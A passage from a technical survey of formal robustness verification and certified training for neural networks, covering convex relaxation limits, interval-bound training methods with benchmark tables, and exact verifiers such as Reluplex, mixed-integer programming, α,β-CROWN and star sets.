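Multi-neuron relaxations also have limits. For an input $x$ between −1 and 1, a network can compute $z_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, -x)$ in one layer, and the smaller of the two, $z_1 - \max(0, z_1 - z_2)$, in the next. At least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is always zero, so the network always outputs 0. Suppose the analysis relaxes all the neurons of each layer jointly, using the smallest convex set that contains their true values. This set contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so it also contains their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the smaller value is 0.5. The analysis therefore gives an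 output range of 0 to 0.5.

Relaxing both layers at once would fix this example. But in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, first released in 2024 under another title, Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that for any fixed, finite limit on how many neurons and layers a method can relax jointly, there are networks for which its bounds are not exact, even if it uses the best possible convex relaxation. They call this a universal convex barrier.

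They also found two ways around it. The first is to add a polynomial number of ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but make the multi-neuron analysis exact. This doesn't work for single-neuron relaxations. The second is to split the input region into convex pieces. In the example above, splitting at $x = 0$ is enough, because no neuron is unstable on either half.

The tightest convex set for the whole network at once would give exact bounds on every linear function of its output. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing this set is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

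### Scepter and very large networks

Much recent work has made existing relaxations faster instead of tighter. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) presented Scepter, which runs DeepPoly on ResNet50, a residual network with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison completed had about 968,000 neurons.

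DeepPoly's substitutions multiply huge tables of coefficients, most of which are zero. The connections between layers mainly determine which entries can be nonzero, not the weights or the image. Other implementations recompute these positions during every analysis, and the GPU is often idle while they do. Scepter computes them once for each architecture and generates code that is reusable for other images and weights. On networks that both systems completed, it was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a leading library for computing such bounds. Its bounds are provably the same as those of the general program it starts from, apart from rounding, so the triangle barrier still applies.

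It is less clear what Scepter proved about the two large networks. The ResNet50 run used CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation radius of 0.00004 and took 190 seconds per image. That radius is about a hundredth of one step in a colour channel and almost 200 times smaller than the common test radius of 2/255. The VGG-16 run used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a radius of 0.000075. It took 909 seconds per image, close to the 1,000-second limit.

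Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both", but their evaluation gives running times and memory use without saying how many images were certified. The runs therefore show that the analysis can finish on networks of this size, but not how often its bounds are tight enough to prove robustness, even at these tiny radii. The DeepZ results from 2018 are more informative here because they include success rates.

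Scepter's clearest gains in what it could prove came on control problems, where a verifier divides the input region into many small pieces and bounds each one separately. One test was to prove 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, with a limit of 25 seconds per property. The procedure proved 12 of them when auto_LiRPA computed the DeepPoly bounds and all 80 when Scepter did. The Scepter runs took under 19 seconds per property, at a median rate of 6.27 million pieces per second. The extra speed mattered less on a second set of 36 problems about the safety of control systems, where Scepter settled 33 and auto_LiRPA 32.

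## Why do looser bounds often train better networks?

Networks trained on interval bounds usually end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter ones, even though interval bounds are the loosest of the common relaxations. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (November 2026) still describes interval bound propagation (IBP), the box analysis that DiffAI already offered, as the basis of most certified training.

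### Training on intervals alone

A DeepMind group showed in 2018 and 2019 how far plain intervals could go. The loss that Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, used has two parts:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat{z}, y).$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $z$ contains the scores for the unperturbed image. $\hat{z}$ contains the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class $y$ and the upper bound for every other class. DiffAI had used a hinge-type penalty instead, and switching to cross-entropy raised certified accuracy on every dataset.

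Merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of scores gave a smaller improvement. The merged layer lets the method bound each margin directly instead of comparing separate bounds on two scores.

The training schedule mattered most. It starts with $\kappa = 1$ and a perturbation radius of zero, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowers $\kappa$ to one half while increasing the radius to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that the radius had to increase gradually, and they often trained with a larger radius than the one they tested.

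They compared the result with the scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's dual method. They checked all the networks with an exact solver, and used a linear program instead for images that took longer than ten minutes.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Clean accuracy, dual method | Certified accuracy, dual method | Clean accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.92% | 96.99% | 98.94% | 97.77% |
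| MNIST | 0.3 | 86.48% | 73.08% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 63.99% | 50.04% | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.97% | 20.79% | 49.49% | 32.04% |

The same solver checked both sets of networks, so the large gaps at 0.3 and 8/255 reflect differences between the networks. Some of the interval-trained networks' lead may come from size, since the group could not run the dual method on its largest network. At 2/255, interval training had no advantage in certified accuracy, and the dual method's best published result, 53.89%, was better.

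Intervals were also much faster. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with the dual method. This speed let the group train a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They certified 6.13% of the images at 1/255, compared with the 0.1% that guessing among 1,000 classes would get right.

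After training, the interval bounds were no longer loose. On MNIST at 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.79% of the images, and the exact solver certified 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals certified 31.56% and the exact solver 32.04%. The networks had adapted to the interval bound, much as Wong and Kolter's networks had adapted to the bound used to train them.

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

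In 2020, Huan Zhang, the lead researcher on CROWN, and several colleagues published CROWN-IBP, which combines fast interval bounds with tighter ones. It computes bounds on the hidden neurons with intervals, then bounds the outputs with a single backward pass of linear bound propagation. Training shifts gradually from these output bounds to plain interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 53.97% at radius 2/255 and 33.38% at 8/255, both slightly higher than Gowal and colleagues achieved.

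The shift back to intervals is strange for a method whose main advantage is a tighter bound. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested what happens without it. They trained the same networks with five different relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure a relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certified on an ordinary MNIST network against the perturbation radius and computed the area under the curve.

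| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. The hBox relaxation uses an interval for each unstable neuron but keeps exact expressions for the stable ones, so its bounds are provably never looser than interval bounds. Training with intervals gave the best result in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP was best by a narrow margin in the other.

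Looser bounds often train better networks because of how gradient descent searches for the weights, not because tightness itself does harm. If hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, then the best network for intervals is at least as good when certified with hBox. A perfect optimizer would therefore never do worse with hBox, as Jovanović and colleagues state in a theorem.

The paradox is strong for large perturbations, but a partly tighter bound can help for small ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods with an automated search. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for plain intervals. The best settings at this radius kept much of the tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, good results required giving up the tighter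 bound almost completely, and intervals had slightly higher certified accuracy, 35.35% to 34.41%.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. One is discontinuity, which means that a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, an adjustable constant $w$ between −1 and 1, and the output $\max(0, x + w) + 1$. The true minimum of the output is 1 for every such $w$. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either a flat line or a sloping one. If $w$ is zero or negative, it uses the flat line and gets the exact bound of 1. If $w$ is positive, it uses the sloping line and the bound is $w$, so the bound falls from 1 to just above 0 as $w$ passes zero. The gradient is zero just before the switch, so gradient descent can't account for the drop.

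The hBox bounds jump when a neuron becomes stable. If we add a second hidden neuron identical to the first and let the output be the difference between them, the output is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as unrelated and gives a lower bound of $-(1 + w)$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ both neurons are always on, their expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues proved that interval and DeepZ bounds never jump.

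DeepZ suffers from the other property, sensitivity. Suppose we move the weights of the first layer a distance $\delta$ along a straight line. With intervals, the output bounds change in a piecewise linear way. In DeepZ, the slope of each strip is $u/(u - \ell)$, a fraction whose top and bottom both depend on $\delta$. The next layer adds many such fractions with different denominators, and the ReLUs after it build new fractions from the sums. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach

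$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1}$$

for a network with $M$ neurons per layer and $B + 1$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is 60,000. This is a worst-case limit and doesn't measure how rough a real loss is, but the group also tracked the losses during MNIST training and found DeepZ's highly nonlinear from early on.

Intervals are the only one of the five relaxations with neither problem. Five relaxations are weak evidence for a theory that relies on two properties, but a further experiment tests discontinuity more directly. The group loosened interval bounds by widening the range of every ReLU input by $\omega$ at both ends. They then made variants that widened the ranges by less, so their bounds were always tighter but jumped as the weights changed. With $\omega = 2$, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4% on MNIST. A variant with few jumps reached 78.3%,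 so here the extra tightness helped more than the jumps hurt. Variants with more and more jumps fell to 68.0%, 24.9% and then 11.3%, which is no better than guessing. With $\omega = 0.01$, the jumps were tiny and every version scored about 86%.

Repairing the tight relaxations proved difficult. If CROWN always uses the sloping line for unstable neurons, it no longer switches between lines, but the bound jumps when a neuron becomes inactive for every input in the region. Using the sloping line for those inactive neurons too removes the jump but makes the bound much looser. Both changes produced worse networks than the original CROWN, and none of the modifications the group tried beat intervals. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that more recent work instead tries to overcome the optimization problems, for example by smoothing the loss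 with Gaussian noise.

### What interval training does to the weights

A smooth loss explains why gradient descent makes progress with intervals, but not why such crude bounds end up nearly exact. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, looked for the reason in the weights. They started with networks that have no ReLUs, where everything can be calculated. If the layers have weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and the input box has radius $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, the smallest box around the outputs has radius $|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon$, while interval propagation gives $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon$. The only difference is whether one takes absolute values after multiplying or before. The ratio of the two radii is the propagation tightness:

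$$\tau = \frac{|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon}{|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon}.$$

For the sum $h_1 + h_2$ in the small network, the true radius is 2 and intervals give 4, so $\tau = 0.5$. The interval bound is loose because $x_2$ reaches the sum by two paths with opposite signs. Intervals are exact ($\tau = 1$) only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign.

This is a severe restriction. In a two-layer network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the product of the matrices has 100 entries, but one can freely choose the signs of only 19. So a network with tight interval bounds cannot compute many of the functions it otherwise could. This accounts for much of the clean accuracy lost in interval training.

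If the box around an image is small enough, each ReLU neuron stays either on or off throughout the box, and the same formula applies to the neurons that are on. Mao and colleagues compared this local tightness with exact values for small MNIST networks. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

Randomly initialized networks have very low tightness $\tau$. It is inversely proportional to the square root of a layer's width and falls exponentially with depth. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, it is about 0.056. Interval training raises it. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks under certain conditions on the gradients, and in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments with ReLUs, $\tau$ rose to 0.98.

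They also measured tightness for several training methods on one four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R trains on attacks and adds a mild interval-based penalty, and SABR computes interval bounds over only part of the allowed region. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from earlier publications.

| Training | Epsilon | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
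|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD attacks | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

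Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 8/255 the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy, but at 2/255 plain IBP has the lowest, and the best network has a tightness of only 0.033. A network can be certified without tight interval bounds if the final check uses a stronger verifier, so for small perturbations plain IBP gives up accuracy for tightness that isn't needed.

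According to the theory, adding depth reduces tightness faster than adding width does, so training must restrict a deeper network more. In interval training on CIFAR-10, the share of training images certified peaked at seven layers, but it kept rising as a seven-layer network was widened. This may help explain why DiffAI's small network beat six much deeper ones in 2019.

### Losses that are no longer upper bounds

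If full interval training restricts a network too much, one can use less of it. The true worst-case loss is at least the loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ found by an attack and at most the loss $L_{\text{IBP}}$ computed with intervals. The leading methods since 2023 use a loss between these two.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first runs PGD to find a harmful input $x_{\text{adv}}$. It then places a small box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that input, shifted where necessary to stay inside the allowed region, and trains on the interval loss for the small box:

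$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{IBP}}(\text{box of radius } \lambda\epsilon \text{ near } x_{\text{adv}}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary interval training, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is training on attacks.

TAPS splits the network into two parts. It propagates intervals through the first part, then runs an attack inside the resulting box of intermediate values to search for the worst input to the second part. The attack tends to underestimate the loss and the intervals to overestimate it, so their errors partly cancel. A variant, STAPS, starts from a small box like SABR's.

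MTL-IBP is simpler still and just averages the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss. De Palma and colleagues introduced both methods in 2024. They call a family of losses expressive if the loss increases continuously and monotonically from $L_{\text{adv}}$ to $L_{\text{IBP}}$ as a parameter $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. SABR is also expressive, with $\lambda$ as the parameter.

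On the small network, suppose PGD has found the true maximum of 2. Intervals over a box of radius $\lambda$ near that point give an upper bound of $2 + 2\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 2.2, compared with 4 for intervals over the full input region. But PGD can also get stuck in the left triangle, where the output is always 0. A box of radius 0.1 around $(-0.9, 0)$ lies entirely inside that triangle, and its upper bound is 0, although the network can output 2 elsewhere. The SABR loss is therefore not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not prove that the network is robust.

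In return, the optimizer has more freedom. When Mao and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both clean and certified accuracy rose until $\lambda$ reached about 0.4. They also found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the propagated box, $\lambda\epsilon$, and much less on the radius $\epsilon$ that the network must withstand.

### Why the certificate is still valid

None of this weakens the final guarantee, because certification doesn't use the training loss. A bad loss can lead to fewer certified images, but not to false certificates. After training, researchers fix the weights and run a separate, sound verifier on every test image with the full perturbation radius. They often use α,β-CROWN, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. An image counts as certified only if the verifier finishes a proof within the time limit.

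These methods depend on strong verifiers. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, fast incomplete bounds certified 51.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. But at 8/255 the complete verifier added less than one percentage point, from 34.64% to 35.44%. Interval training leaves little slack in the bounds at the larger radius, so the fast bounds certify nearly all the images that the complete verifier can.

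The complete checks are slow. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image and spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best. They would like training methods to aim for networks that are quick to verify, so that verification doesn't rely on ever longer time limits.

### Learning from a teacher

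Networks trained on attacks are much more accurate than certifiable ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that advantage through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and trains only on PGD attacks.

De Palma's CC-DIST, published in February, compares the networks just before their last affine layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's value for neuron $i$ on the unperturbed image. The student's value under perturbation lies between interval bounds, and CC-DIST pulls these bounds towards the student's value on the attacked image by the same weighted average that CC-IBP uses. With $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ as the resulting lower and upper values, the extra penalty is

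$$\sum_i \max\left\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\ (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\right\}.$$

Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised CC-IBP's average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and its certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy did not change measurably. On the reduced ImageNet at 1/255, CC-DIST reached 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, compared with 15.96% and 6.13% reported by Gowal and colleagues in 2019.

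AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced in June, compares only the predicted class probabilities:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\Vert\, P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. Ordinary training on attacks always rewards a larger margin for the correct class, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 1%, the student's score for "cat" should exceed its score for "dog" by $\log 90$, or about 4.5. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

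### Certified accuracy in 2026

Fair comparisons were hard until Mao, Balauca and Vechev released CTBench in 2025. It implements the main methods in one library and tunes them systematically, which gave many of them higher certified accuracies than previously published. The table combines CTBench's results with newer ones, and each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

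| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS, CTBench | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
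| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, but by a small margin. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, results varied by up to half a percentage point, about the size of AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST. In a direct comparison, Melis and colleagues found a much larger gap of 5.4 points at 2/255. But they ran CC-DIST with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified only 59.80% of the images, far below its published result.

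On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by about 2.5 points with almost the same clean accuracy and without a teacher. Tuning can therefore matter as much as a new loss. Even plain IBP, once retuned, certified 94.00% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%.

Many of these figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their numbers comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. The certificates are still correct for the images tested, but the figures overstate how often such a network could be certified on new images.

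At 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen from 32.04% in 2019 to 35.84%, and carefully tuned interval bounds alone reach 35.35%. SortNet, a different kind of network published in 2022, reaches 40.39%. Its design guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, so an image is certified whenever the correct class leads by more than $2\epsilon$. At small radii, however, SortNet trails AD-CERT by eight points on CIFAR-10 and ten on TinyImageNet.

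### Lost accuracy and unproved robustness

Melis and colleagues also tested the teachers, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Student, trained with AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

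The zero comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. De Palma's larger test supports it, since a similar teacher with 78.16% clean accuracy had no certificates among the first 500 test images, with a limit of ten minutes each. But a sample of ten can mislead. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues again found no certificates among ten images, while De Palma's teacher, with similar clean accuracy, had certificates for 17.4% of 500.

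The student's true accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points. The teacher's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 0 to 41.99%, although in exact checks on small MNIST networks, the true figure has usually been closer to the accuracy under attack than to the certified accuracy.

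If the attack gives a roughly correct estimate of the teacher's robustness, the student is about five points less robust than its teacher. The 6.15-point gap between the teacher's accuracy under attack and the student's certified accuracy then consists of 5.30 points of lost robustness and 0.85 points without a proof. The student loses far more accuracy on unperturbed images, almost 20 points. Since the teacher was also trained to resist perturbations of 8/255, most of that loss comes from making robustness provable.

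At smaller radii, better proofs could still help a little. The AD-CERT student at 2/255 classifies 68.39% of images correctly under attack and has certificates for 65.08%, so a stronger verifier could certify up to 3.3 points more. The student's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's, so even at this radius the network is a bigger problem than the verifier.

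## What do exact methods compute, and what does exactness cost?

The best certified accuracies depend on complete verifiers, which settle cases that a single relaxation cannot decide. Researchers often call both complete verification and reachability analysis exact, but the two compute different things. A complete verifier gives an exact answer to one question, such as whether a network can ever output more than 2.5, and stops once it has the answer. Exact reachability analysis computes the whole reachable set and the inputs that lead to each part of it.

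Computing the reachable set takes more work than checking one property. For the small network $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, one interval calculation is enough to prove that $y$ never reaches 5, but computing the reachable set requires going through all four triangles into which the two ReLUs divide the input square.

### Reluplex

The simplex method is a standard way to solve linear programs. It assigns a value to every variable and repeatedly corrects values that fall outside their limits, while keeping all the equations true. It cannot handle a ReLU directly. One workaround is to set each neuron to on or off, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat for every combination. Katz and colleagues note that this works only for very small networks, because there are so many combinations.

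The Reluplex algorithm waits as long as possible before splitting the problem into cases where a neuron is active or inactive. It gives each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It corrects these mismatches along with any values outside their bounds.

Their example has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two neurons with inputs $x$ and $-x$, and an output that sums the two neurons. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1.

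| $x$ | First neuron, in and out | Second neuron, in and out | Output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | output is below 0.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | first neuron breaks the ReLU rule |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | first neuron's input differs from $x$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | second neuron's input differs from $-x$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 | none |

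Reluplex finds the answer, $x = 0.5$, without assuming that either neuron is on or off. In larger networks, it may correct the same neuron repeatedly. After five corrections, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

Reluplex reduces the number of splits in two further ways. It uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable, which often shows that a neuron can only be on or only be off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined whether each of the others was on or off. When the limits on a variable contradict each other, the algorithm identifies which split caused the contradiction and undoes every split made since.

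On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 problems in about ten days of total running time and timed out on the other five. Property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, was proved on 41 networks. Each proof took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible on-off combinations of 300 neurons.

### Mixed-integer programming

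Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake left the search to general-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input $h$ between $\ell$ and $u$, they add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le h - \ell(1 - a).$$

The constraints force the output $z$ to equal $h$ if $a = 1$ and 0 if $a = 0$, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver can also maximize or minimize an objective subject to these constraints, and Tjeng and colleagues used this to measure the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

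Such a solver starts by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints on $h$ and $z$ then describe the triangle relaxation. For the small network, this relaxation gives the bound of 3 again, with $a = 0.75$ for both neurons. The solver then picks one of the fractional variables, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and solves a new relaxation for each case. So this exact method solves a series of convex relaxations.

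The solver's speed depends heavily on the bounds $\ell$ and $u$. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, and a provably stable neuron needs no whole-number variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with fast-to-compute interval bounds and use linear programs only for neurons that those bounds don't prove stable. Networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method have few unstable neurons, so the solver has few whole-number variables to handle.

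General solvers can take too long when a problem needs many splits. Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks. It solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five after four hours each. According to its logs, it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

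### Branch and bound on the small network

This kind of search is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound settles the property, and otherwise splits the problem into cases and repeats. Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output never exceeds 2.5.

| Case | Upper bound on $y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | $x_1 + 2 \le 3$ | open |
| $h_1 \le 0$ | $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \le 2$ | proved |
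| $h_1 \ge 0$ | $\frac{1}{2}(3x_1 + x_2) + 1 \le 3$ | open |
| $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ | proved |
| $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1 \le 2$ | proved |

Splitting on $h_1$ settles only the case $h_1 \le 0$. In the other case, the bound is still 3, because at the corner $(1, 1)$ the first neuron outputs 2 and the second neuron's triangle allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. Splitting this case on $h_2$ removes the last triangle and completes the proof. The search ends with three cases instead of four because it didn't have to split the first case again. In a large network, skipping splits like this determines whether a proof finishes.

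Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron as active or inactive, only linear functions remain, and a linear program gives the exact answer for that case. This makes the method complete, but with $n$ unstable neurons there can be as many as $2^n$ cases to solve.

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square at $x_1 = 0$ and then the right half at $x_2 = 0$ gives triangle bounds of 4/3 for the left half and 2.5 for each of the other two pieces, which is just enough to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5. But a square of width $w$ at the corner $(1, 1)$ has a triangle bound of $2 + w/2$, however small $w$ is. Splitting the input into small enough pieces can therefore prove any limit above 2, but it can never prove that $y$ is at most 2, which splitting on neurons proves after two splits.

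Input splitting works best when a network has few inputs. PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds and splits

The leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds with linear bound propagation instead of a linear programming solver. The α part optimizes the slopes of the lower lines, and the β part uses the information from each split.

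Suppose a skip connection adds $x_1$ to the small network's output, and consider the case in which both neurons are off. The output is then just $x_1$, and the input box alone gives an upper bound of 1. But both neurons can be off only in the left triangle, where $x_1$ is never positive. Since $h_1 \le 0$ and $h_2 \le 0$ in this case, subtracting multiples of them can only raise the expression:

$$x_1 \;\le\; x_1 - \beta_1 h_1 - \beta_2 h_2, \qquad \beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0.$$

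With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.5$, the right-hand side is exactly 0, the true maximum. Any allowed values of β give a valid bound, as with the slopes, so the verifier can improve β and the slopes together by gradient steps. A GPU can do this for many cases at once.

The verifier can also add cutting planes, extra inequalities that rule out points the relaxation allows but the network never produces. These help it get past the limit on relaxations that treat each neuron separately. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver along with the tight bounds it has already computed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that are already safe and tightens the hidden neurons' bounds on the rest. On one set of stability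 problems for neural controllers, it cut the total running time by more than half.

A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN is largely a fast incomplete verifier, using a relaxation similar to Wong and Kolter's, run repeatedly on smaller and smaller cases. The relaxation determines how many cases the search needs, and splitting recovers the precision that the relaxation loses.

### Computing the whole set with star sets

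An algorithm can compute the exact reachable set by passing the input region through the network and cutting it wherever a neuron changes state. Each piece then passes through the ReLU without approximation. The pieces are difficult to represent because a cut zonotope is usually no longer a zonotope.

A star set solves this by adding linear constraints to a zonotope's formula:

$$\{\, c + V t \;:\; C t \le d \,\}.$$

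Here $c$ is the centre, the columns of $V$ are directions, and $t$ is a vector of coefficients. If the only constraints are that each entry of $t$ lies between −1 and 1, the set is a zonotope. An affine layer changes $c$ and $V$ as it would for a zonotope and leaves the constraints unchanged.

At an unstable neuron, the algorithm makes two copies of the star. It constrains the neuron's input to be at least 0 in one copy and at most 0 in the other, where it also sets the neuron's value to 0. Both copies are star sets, and neither contains any extra points. Checking whether a neuron is unstable on a given star takes up to two linear programs, one for each bound.

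For the small network, $t$ is the input $(x_1, x_2)$. The star for the right triangle has the square's constraints plus $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, and its output is $2x_1$. Each of the other three triangles has its own star.

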